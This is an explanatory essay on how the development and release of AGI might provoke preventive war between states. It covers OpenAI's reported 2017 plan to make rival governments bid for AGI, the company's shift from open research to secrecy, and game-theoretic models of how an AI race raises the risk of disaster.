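# Geopolitical chaos and war between world powers as expected consequences of releasing AGI

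## What AI developers have feared, and the ideas behind it

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) expect that states may go to war over it if they succeed. They fear that a laboratory will build a machine that outperforms people at almost any intellectual work, and that governments will fight to get it or to stop it. Scholars of international relations have treated sudden shifts of power as a cause of war since Thucydides. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, write in *AI and International Security* that preventive war becomes attractive to a state when an opponent may be about to gain the upper hand. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that he and others strongly suspected AI would reshape policy as nuclear weapons reshaped geopolitics.

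Discussions of AI and conflict often conflate three dangers. The first, and the subject here, is war over AGI (artificial general intelligence), in which states fight because one of them has, or will soon have, a system that the others cannot accept it having. The second is war fought with AI weapons. Two countries could use autonomous drones against each other over a border or a shipping lane, in a dispute that has nothing to do with AGI. The third is loss of human control, in which the threat comes from the AI itself, and which could happen while states are at peace.

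The dangers make one another worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race to AGI would speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis, and would take time and money away from research on keeping AI under control. A government might also attack a rival's project because it expects the rival to lose control of its AI.

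### The terms

AGI is an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people; a single such system could draft a treaty, repair a power grid's software and plan a vaccine trial. Definitions vary considerably. OpenAI's website describes AGI as "a system that can solve human-level problems", which sets no clear threshold, while Rendall and his co-authors require performance at the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, finds that most definitions combine human-level performance with breadth and some autonomy. A few writers maintain that AGI has already arrived, so a claim about "the arrival of AGI" means little unless its author defines the term.

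Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, such as a single system that outclasses the leading cryptographers, generals and chemists. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. For example, a model might design a better successor in six months, and that successor might design the next one in two. Developers also call this process recursive self-improvement.

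A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. A state that could find and destroy every enemy missile submarine and mobile launcher in one morning would have such an advantage, because no one could retaliate.

Three further terms come from the study of war. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, such as bombing a half-finished data centre because of what it may run in two years. A pre-emptive attack aims to stop an imminent one, such as hitting missiles as their crews prepare to fire them. Writers on AGI often use the two words interchangeably. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, the United States builds data centres for fear of falling behind China, and China sees them as a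 bid for dominance and builds its own. A commitment problem arises when a state has no way to bind itself to a promise. A government six months away from superintelligence may sincerely promise to leave its neighbours alone, but nobody could hold it to that promise afterwards, so a neighbour may prefer to fight while it still can.

### How near developers think AGI is

Many leaders of AI laboratories think AGI is close. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that another year or two of scaling, meaning the use of ever more computing power, would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he described AI as surpassing human capabilities in one domain after another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from November, reports the company's own measurements of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Between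 March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), citing the report, cautions that some of the gain may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over, and OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* says that AI models have recently solved century-old mathematics problems. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that many laboratory leaders expect superintelligence within three to five years if scaling continues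 to work, but that other researchers are more sceptical. Chatham House left AGI out of an April 2026 paper partly because experts disagree about what achieving it would entail.

### Five steps from a machine to a war

A war over AGI would be the last of five steps: a highly capable system exists, other states learn of it, they believe it will shift power decisively, they don't trust its owner to show restraint, and they act by theft, coercion, sabotage or force. Any of these steps could fail to happen. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, all five would happen about one time in three. Nobody knows the real odds, but the calculation shows that a sequence can be unlikely even when each step seems likely.

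AGI may never arrive, or may arrive too slowly to alarm anyone. Segal points out that progress will need new kinds of model and may run into unforeseen bottlenecks. Even a brilliant invention has to go through procurement and production before it changes an army. But a single dangerous ability might be enough to cause a crisis, even in a system that isn't AGI. Pruet and colleagues draw attention to "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary ability in a narrow area such as breaking into computers.

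Other states then have to find out, which is difficult because satellites can count missile silos and bombers but can't show what a model can do. Pruet and his co-authors think that an adversary may find it essentially impossible to see advances made within a small data centre. Governments can also be unaware of what companies in their own countries have discovered. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that three US cybersecurity bodies said in a joint statement on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use, though without an immediate and widespread threat. Those companies chose to tell the US government, but the Chinese government would have to rely on spies, inference or US announcements.

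A government that knows about the system must also believe it will change the balance of power, and opinion is most divided on this point. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would lower the risk of preventive war. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, described decision-makers who hear from one side that AI will wipe out humanity and from the other that it cannot do simple arithmetic.

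Pruet and his co-authors illustrate what a believer might fear. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century's progress at the old rate in the following decade, and submarines, which deter nuclear attack because an enemy cannot find them, might no longer be safe. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could bring about any such reversal. He argues that no state could rehearse a disarming strike in the real world, and that the defender could answer with decoys, random movement, computers cut off from networks and other ways of delivering a warhead. His case seems technically strong, but it does less to settle what frightened leaders would do. Karl Mueller, another contributor, holds that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever its actual state.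 Fear that a rival is about to gain a disarming capability could prompt an attack even if the capability is a fantasy, so the sequence can begin at its third step.

The speed of the expected change matters as much as its size. Pruet and his co-authors imagine two nations, one permanently behind in AI. The leader can race ahead or accept an agreement that keeps the two roughly level; the follower can try to cripple the leader's programme or wait. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the follower loses by attacking and can live with the results of waiting. If they arrive abruptly and decide everything, waiting may cost it more than a war would. (Game theorists have worked out the follower's choice formally.)

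Distrust is the fourth step. A credible agreement would break the sequence, but the commitment problem makes one hard to reach. Mueller suggests reassurance through transparency or shared technology, and Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help monitor arms control or let countries make binding commitments. But civilian and military AI often work in the same way. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also write in the RAND collection, conclude that inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets, which few states would allow.

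The last step could be espionage, coercion, sabotage or open force, which differ greatly in gravity. Some analysts think espionage would soon erase any lead, and with it the reason to fight, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, has the model. Coercion might mean threats against a laboratory's staff or its supply of chips. Sabotage could stay covert, so the victim would not know whom to punish. Open force is the hardest to picture because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either country going to war over seemingly harmless activity in a rival's data centres. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a visible intelligence explosion would make such a gamble more likely. Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced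 chips, is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

### What "release" means

A laboratory can release AGI by publishing the weights for anyone to download, selling access to paying customers, admitting a few chosen partners, or doing several of these at once, so the release may not happen on a single day, though people speak as if it would. In November 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.2 on general sale and offered the same underlying model, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.2. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), organisations have to pass a verification programme or be Anthropic's enterprise customers to get Mythos. People disagree about whether this means Anthropic has "released" the more dangerous version.

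Internal deployment, a laboratory's own use of a system it has not released, comes before any of this. An intelligence explosion would happen at this stage, since the systems doing the research would be working for their makers. Developers already rely on such models. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal survey preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Amodei's proposals for legislation also cover this stage. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists among them a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor.

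Rival governments respond to an AGI system when they learn about it. A leaked memo or a stolen test result could set off a crisis a year before the public launch, and the dangerous period might be over by launch day. If release gives every major state the system, the motive for a preventive attack weakens because no state holds it alone, but small groups may then gain the means to do great harm.

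### Secrecy, shelter and timing

Secrecy is one of three practical responses for developers who take this fear seriously. A rival that does not know about the system has no reason to attack it, but one that suspects something and cannot check may assume the worst. Sarah Kreps, in the collection that carries her name, sees the main danger in this uncertainty, during a long period before AGI when states misjudge one another's abilities and intentions.

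Shelter is meant for the last step and can protect both machines and people. Mueller's proposals include hardening infrastructure and concealing AGI facilities so that an attacker would expect to fail. The best-known example of shelter for people is a bunker that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly mentioned in 2023. Other countries may see a fortified laboratory as a sign of hostile preparations, which is another case of the security dilemma.

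Of the possible responses, informed people disagree most openly about the timing of release. Kreps thinks a faster, more transparent race could steady relations between states by shortening the period of guesswork. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher writing in the same volume, regards speed itself as the danger because hurried competitors cut corners on safety and security. Amodei wants to slow down but is also determined that authoritarian states should not build powerful AI first. At the end of November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

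## OpenAI's 2017 idea of making rival governments bid for AGI

Developers who expect AGI to set states against one another usually treat that as a danger to avoid, but in 2017 some of OpenAI's executives considered making money from it. People inside the company called the idea the "countries plan". Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in *The New Yorker* in April 2026, in an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for which they spoke with Altman and more than a hundred people close to him.

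### A laboratory short of money

OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than two years old. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for it, but Elon Musk, another founder, urged them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound hopeless. In an account of its relations with Musk, OpenAI says that the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, and that its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would need far more resources than they had imagined.

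In 2017, Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as policy and ethics adviser. Hedley presented OpenAI's executives with slides on how to avert a catastrophic arms race. He suggested that OpenAI could build a coalition of AI laboratories, which would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO to make sure the technology was safe to deploy. As Hedley remembers it, Brockman did not see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

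Brockman made a counterproposal: OpenAI should get China, Russia and other powerful states to compete for its technology, possibly at auction, and profit from their rivalry. Hedley hoped the idea would fade, as outlandish brainstorming suggestions tend to. Farrow and Marantz report that the executives instead grew more excited about it and discussed it with at least one potential donor. Later that month, several employees talked about quitting, and the executives dropped the plan. Landymore's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, says the plan ended "months later". The two accounts are consistent if the donor conversation came some time after Brockman first suggested the idea.

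### Documents, memories and denials

OpenAI rejects this account. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes the company as calling it "ridiculous" and saying that people had at most "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the reporters Farrow and Marantz described two other replies. Farrow said the company had described the plan as one of many ideas it considered for a time. Marantz recalled the company also saying that people had talked about giving the technology to other governments, not selling it.

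Those who replied all concede that some such conversation took place, but dispute how serious it was or what it was for. The claim about giving would matter if true, because shared access weakens the motive for a preventive attack. But the former employees remember a plan to raise money, which a gift would not do.

Farrow and Marantz cite both interviews and records from the time for their central claims that Brockman made the counterproposal and that the executives warmed to it. Much of the other detail comes from memory. Brockman's words appear only as Hedley recalls them, and a junior researcher recalled years later having privately thought the plan "insane" at a company meeting. The reporters also state that executives spoke to a donor, but they don't name a witness or a document for it.

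Some of the investigation's sources now compete with OpenAI. Jack Clark, an important witness who was OpenAI's policy director in 2017, now works for Anthropic. The investigation also drew on memos by Amodei and by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) points out that both left to found their own AI companies. This is a reason for caution, though the reporters did test claims made by Altman's opponents. They spent months investigating damaging rumours these opponents had spread about his private life, and reported finding no evidence for them.

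A less detailed version of the story had come out earlier. In *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*, Al-Sibai reported on a 2024 interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired that year. Aschenbrenner said he had heard "from multiple people" that OpenAI's leaders had once planned to fund and sell AGI through a bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments. This is hearsay, and his informants may have been the same people who later talked to *The New Yorker*, so it is hard to count as independent confirmation. It does show that the story was circulating two years before the magazine published it.

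On balance it seems likely that senior people took the plan seriously for a while. Farrow himself says that it never came to fruition.

### How the plan would have raised money

Clark told the reporters that Brockman wanted to set up "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In the textbook version, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stayed silent than if both informed.

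The same structure works with two countries and a company that offers them AGI. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has reported that OpenAI used any. Suppose the company charges a fee of 1, being the only country with AGI is worth 3, and being the only one without it is a loss of 3. If both countries have it, neither gains an advantage, and each has lost the fee.

| | Country B does not pay | Country B pays |
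|---|---|---|
| **Country A does not pay** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A loses 3, B gets 2 |
| **Country A pays** | A gets 2, B loses 3 | A loses 1, B loses 1 |

A does better by paying, whatever B does. If B refuses, A gets 2 by paying and 0 by refusing. If B pays, A loses 1 by paying and 3 by refusing. The same is true for B, so both should pay. The company then collects its fee twice, and A and B each lose 1, although both could have had 0 by refusing.

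The loss of 3 makes the scheme coercive. Clark said that it "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous", and in the table that danger comes from the company's willingness to sell to the other side. Paying remains each country's best choice at any fee below 3, so the company could raise its price until both customers were almost as badly off as a country left out.

A bidding war in the strict sense differs in that only one bidder wins. With the same numbers, a country would bid up to 6 for exclusive rights, the difference between having AGI alone (a gain of 3) and a rival having it alone (a loss of 3). The company would earn about as much as it could by selling to both at the highest price they would pay. But an exclusive sale carries a greater risk of war, because it gives one rival the kind of sudden lead that can make preventive war attractive to the other, while selling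 to everyone leaves them roughly level. Clark's phrase "all of the nations" suggests selling to everyone, but the talk of bidding suggests an exclusive sale, and the executives may never have settled which they meant.

The table leaves out most of what real governments could do. They could build their own systems or steal the company's model weights. The United States, where OpenAI is based, could forbid the sale or take over the laboratory. The two countries could also agree to refuse, which would return each to 0 if they trusted each other to keep the agreement. An international body like the one Hedley proposed might have helped them do that.

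The choice between cooperating and winning had still not been settled nine years later. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told employees in October 2026 about three proposals for developing AI safely. Under one of them, a single firm would disable everyone else's chips.

### Did it work for nuclear weapons?

Hedley summed up the thinking behind the plan as "It worked for nuclear weapons, why not for A.I.?" This is his reading of his colleagues' reasoning, and none of them is on record as saying it. But the comparison with nuclear weapons was familiar at OpenAI from the start. Marantz says that Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in an email to Musk in May 2015, before the company existed.

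The history of nuclear weapons supports the claim that this "worked" in the sense that fear of a rival got the weapons funded. The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, and it kept spending after the war because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. But the American government ran the project for its own use, and no company owned the bomb and offered it to both Washington and Moscow. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that with nuclear energy, a government project developed the military side first and then worked with private companies. A private seller of a decisive weapon would have been new, and any government that took the weapon seriously would have had a strong reason to seize the company.

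The seller would also have needed a monopoly on AGI, and the US monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Patel mentioned that Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, planned after the war to buy the rights to every uranium deposit in the world, unaware that the Soviet Union had huge deposits of its own. A country that had paid a fortune for AGI might find just as quickly that its rival had built or stolen an equivalent.

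"Worked" could also mean that the rivalry stayed peaceful. The nuclear powers did avoid a nuclear war, but they relied on conditions that an auction of AGI would not create. Each side could retaliate after an attack, and cheating on an arms agreement gained little. Aschenbrenner argued that the arms control of the 1980s succeeded because when both sides hold about 10,000 warheads, a cheat who builds 10,000 more still faces destruction. If the agreed number had been zero, a single hidden warhead would have upset the balance. He thinks AGI resembles the second situation, because a lead of three months might be decisive. But James Fearon, as the previous section noted, doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power at all. If Fearon is right, selling AGI would be less dangerous than Hedley feared, and governments would have less reason to pay a ransom for it.

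The nuclear powers also spent decades trying to stop the spread of the bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, they promised not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. Selling AGI to the highest bidder would have gone against the part of nuclear history that governments worked hardest to get right. Even so, a good outcome was at times far from assured. Aschenbrenner recalled that Eisenhower and Kennedy both threatened full nuclear war over West Berlin, and found it "kind of insane" that this had gone well.

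### Who objected, and why it mattered

Hedley was appalled that his colleagues talked of selling AGI while accepting that it might be the most destructive technology ever invented. He asked what would happen if they sold it to Putin. He also objected that the plan might cause a war between great powers.

The auction might have led to war because OpenAI would have had to advertise AGI to rival governments, whereas a government building AGI itself can try to avoid alarming its rivals by keeping quiet. Every bidder would have learned that AGI was coming, that its enemies wanted it, and that OpenAI expected it to change the balance of power. Those are the second and third of the five steps from AGI to war, and OpenAI would have had a financial interest in taking governments through them.

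Hedley does not believe that this argument stopped the plan. He thinks Altman was always more worried about losing staff than about a war. Hedley is guessing at Altman's motives, but OpenAI had good reason to fear resignations. It had recruited researchers by presenting itself as a safer alternative to Google, and Marantz says that Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google to join. Researchers who had joined for the mission could leave if they thought OpenAI had abandoned it, and without them OpenAI would have had little to offer any government. OpenAI's 2018 Charter listed a competitive race as one of the dangers of AGI.

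### Altman's reports of a Chinese AGI project

According to Landymore's summary, Farrow and Marantz also report that from 2017 onwards Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public funds to keep up. When they pressed him for a source, he said he had "heard things".

An official who looked into the claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". Landymore's statement that Altman had "made it all up" goes further than the official's quoted words, since Altman may have been passing on a rumour he believed. One unnamed official also could not have ruled out every secret programme in China. Still, Altman was asking for billions, and the investigation reports no evidence from him that anyone could check.

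A report of a rival's project can push a government to spend more, as a rival's bid would at an auction, even if the project does not exist. If Washington had believed Altman and paid, Beijing might have noticed a large American programme and started its own in response, so the false report would have helped create the project it described. Since then, AI companies have often invoked a race with China in arguments over regulation as well as money.

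Foreign governments have also become a source of funds for the industry. Farrow describes critics in the national security establishment who worry that Altman's pursuit of money from the Gulf states could give an autocrat outsized control over the most powerful technology on Earth. OpenAI is building a data centre in the United Arab Emirates that Marantz says will cover seven times the area of Central Park. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, treat the Gulf deals and the countries plan together as national security concerns. The two are only partly alike, because a government that pays for a data centre is not bidding against its enemies for AGI. Farrow also acknowledges that raising money in the Middle East has become standard practice in Silicon Valley.

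## OpenAI's move from open research to secrecy

To auction AGI, OpenAI would have had to tell rival governments what it was building, but it became more secretive over its first eight years. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to publish its work, and by 2023 it would not disclose even the size of its main model. Its leaders worried at different times that people would misuse the technology, that competitors would copy it, and that a foreign state would take it. They rarely mentioned foreign states, and when they did, it was mostly in private.

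### The promise of 2015

In its founding announcement, quoted by Fortune (2015), OpenAI said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and promised to share any patents. The founders also thought openness could be safe. In answers he drafted for a magazine in March 2016, Greg Brockman suggested that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check, an argument that could also apply to states.

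The promise had limits from the start. In a November 2015 email, Sam Altman planned to require the board's consent for the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published the email in response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk. The announcement, as reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), also qualified the promise, expressing the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) lacks the word "safely". On an early mission page, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but expected to need formal procedures for keeping some technologies private on safety grounds.

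### What the founders wrote in private

On 2 January 2016, less than a month after the launch, Ilya Sutskever argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. An unnamed correspondent had warned Musk that open-source AI might increase the danger to the world, and had sent him a blog post on the subject. Sutskever replied that the post concerned a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. He argued that if this can happen, and if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then a laboratory that publishes everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He took the "open" in OpenAI's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk answered "Yup".

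Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its mission, and OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange to show that Musk had never expected it to open-source AGI. The quotation stops just before a parenthesis, included in the court records, in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". So for at least one founder, openness was partly a way to hire people. Sutskever gave misuse as the reason to end it. He didn't mention governments, though a government could be the unscrupulous builder he described.

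On 21 July 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with the comment "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely and proposed three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, from 2018 a for-profit company that also made hardware, and eventually a "Government project", with question marks for the date. The text that follows is redacted.

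The founders were then discussing a new legal structure that could raise more money, so the exchange was not a decision to publish less. But Musk feared that a foreign state would obtain OpenAI's work, and a government project would very probably have been secret. His fear is hard to reconcile with the countries plan of the same year, because a government that will do "whatever it takes" may prefer stealing AGI to paying for it.

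By September the founders were arguing about a different danger, that one person or company might rule over everyone else. Musk wanted initial control of the planned company, and Sutskever and Brockman told him that this could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which they and Musk also feared Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, could create. A foreign government that took this possibility seriously would have a motive for a preventive attack, but the founders did not draw that conclusion in the emails that have been released.

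Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI for Musk's car company, Tesla, made the commercial argument for secrecy. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not match Google's spending. If it kept doing research in the open, it might be helping Google "for free", because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and called it exactly right.

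Brockman had written to Musk that same evening that OpenAI needed to keep the moral high ground. He wanted OpenAI to convey a "better red than dead" outlook, and added that "we're not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". The Cold War slogan meant that living under communism was better than dying in a nuclear war. Brockman was discussing competition with Google, so he probably meant that OpenAI should accept defeat by another laboratory rather than take reckless risks. OpenAI published his email in 2024 and wrote in the same post that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI".

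### The Charter of 2018

In April 2018 OpenAI adopted a Charter, a short public statement of its principles. OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The Charter does not include the commercial argument Karpathy had made ten weeks earlier. OpenAI did not define "security", which could cover theft by a foreign state as well as misuse by criminals. Its stated worry about a race was that developers would have no time for adequate safety precautions.

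The Charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

If OpenAI kept this promise, there would be one fewer competitor, and the leader would have less reason to cut corners. But OpenAI could hardly judge that a rival had a better-than-even chance of success if the rival was hiding its progress. OpenAI also decides for itself who counts as value-aligned, and it is hard to imagine it stopping work to assist a Chinese state project.

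OpenAI kept the Charter, including the 2018 promise, when it restructured in 2025. Altman (2026) left the promise out of a new list, *Our principles*. He instead expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Unlike the 2018 promise, this statement mentions governments, but it does not specify what would trigger this cooperation or commit OpenAI to stop competing.

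### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's forecast of reduced publishing in February 2019, when it presented GPT-2, a program that wrote coherent paragraphs by predicting one word after another. It withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code, and published a much smaller version. Its researchers feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), written by Sutskever, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and others, cited the Charter's forecast.

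These reasons all concern misuse. The researchers noted that some of those already spreading falsehoods online had political aims, but they did not suggest that a government might steal GPT-2 or fight over it. They conceded that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped mainly to gain time for discussion.

According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), OpenAI then released the model in stages, publishing four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest. Between stages, it gave larger versions to outside researchers, including a group at the University of Texas at Austin that studied whether statistical methods could detect GPT-2's writing. OpenAI reserved the right to change its plan if a partner found something worrying or if people misused the version already released. By the last stage, other developers had released larger models, but OpenAI still published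 the full weights, partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI reported "minimal evidence of misuse so far" of GPT-2. Altman has since called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive models so that society can adjust to each one. The small amount of misuse is only weak evidence about more capable systems. The episode is also a poor guide to secrecy towards other states, because OpenAI judged in May 2019 that many organisations could already train something like the second-smallest version, so a foreign government had little reason to steal that version.

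Iterative deployment may be OpenAI's more important legacy for the risk of war. A foreign government that sees a slightly better model every few months is less likely to conclude that everything is about to change at once. But this works only if a company's released models are close to the best it has.

### GPT-4 and the competitive landscape

By March 2023 OpenAI was selling its models. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains long tables of exam results but no information on the model's size, hardware, training data, training method or use of computing power. The company cited safety and "the competitive landscape", which most naturally means that it did not want other companies to copy its work. Karpathy had made that argument privately in 2018, and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's early promise to keep nothing private for private benefit.

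OpenAI had also tried to find out whether the launch would speed up the race. It recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect what it called acceleration risk: falling safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and faster progress towards powerful AI. They predicted that another six months' delay and a quieter launch would both reduce this risk. After six months of safety work, OpenAI launched without the further delay. It added that a quiet launch has a limited effect when a product has new abilities that anyone can try.

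OpenAI separately evaluated GPT-4's effect on international stability and concluded that the most likely effect was more demand for competing products in other countries. It listed factors that could speed up the race, including governments' innovation policies, informal alliances between states and existing export controls. This was a mild rivalry in which countries would want their own chatbots. OpenAI treated it as a possible consequence of the launch and did not cite it as a reason for withholding anything.

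OpenAI did not give rivalry between states as a reason for secrecy in any of its public documents from the 2015 announcement to the GPT-4 report. In the emails, a foreign state appears as a reason to change course once, in July 2017. There may have been other instances, since the emails were selected for a lawsuit and contain many redactions. On the available evidence, OpenAI stopped publishing because of concerns about misuse and competition, and fear of war played little part.

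### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

Sutskever's argument was about published methods, which help others to build AI. Knowing how far a rival has got can also be dangerous, even if it helps nobody build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, showed this with a simple mathematical model.

In the model, several teams race to build the first AI, and the winner takes everything. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works safely. At a level of 0.7, for example, the chance of disaster is 30%. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. A rival's safe victory is worth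 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose, for illustration, that team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6, that both know these figures, and that enmity is 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3, and B could beat it with a safety level just under 0.3. B would accept the resulting chance of disaster, about 70%, because a win for A is worth nothing to it. So A has to cut its safety level to 0.2, where B could only tie by taking no precautions. A then wins with an 80% chance of disaster.

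With enmity at 0.5, B would get some benefit from A's safe success, and A could afford a safety level of 0.4. In general the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

*s* = (lead) / *e*

Suppose instead that neither team knows any capability, including its own, that each capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that enmity is again 1. If a team cuts its safety level, *s*, by a hundredth, its chance of winning rises by about a hundredth, and each extra win is worth *s*. But its AI also becomes a hundredth less safe in the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is 0.5, so both teams choose that level and the chance of disaster is 50%.

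If each team knew both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster would average 67%, because the average gap between two such random numbers is one third. Knowing the gap makes a team with a big lead more careful, but in three races out of four the lead is less than 0.5, and knowing it makes the leader less careful. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls this effect of information surprising, and adds that more teams and more enmity can also raise the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill.

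The model supports ignorance more clearly than it supports secrecy, since a secretive laboratory still knows its own capability. In the two-team example, if each team knows only its own capability, each does best to set its safety level at half that number. The average chance of disaster is then 67%, the same as with full knowledge. Secrecy helps if capabilities can range up to 2, so that skill counts for more, because the danger is then about 33%, compared with 42% under full knowledge. But if capabilities range only up to 1 and enmity falls to 0.5, secrecy raises the danger from 42% to 56%.

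The prize for winning may matter more than what each competitor knows. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a newer model, which takes several starting numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, three companies race at full speed for 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. It would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. In every case reported, removing the contest between the companies, before any other change, closes most of the gap between racing and coordination.

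### The case against secrecy

In these models, teams can speed up or slow down but cannot attack one another. Secrecy may make real states more likely to attack, because a government that cannot check its suspicions may assume the worst. Its military planners have good reason to do so, since they would be blamed for missing a real threat. The government could then attack a laboratory that is years away from AGI, a mistake that inspecting the laboratory would have prevented.

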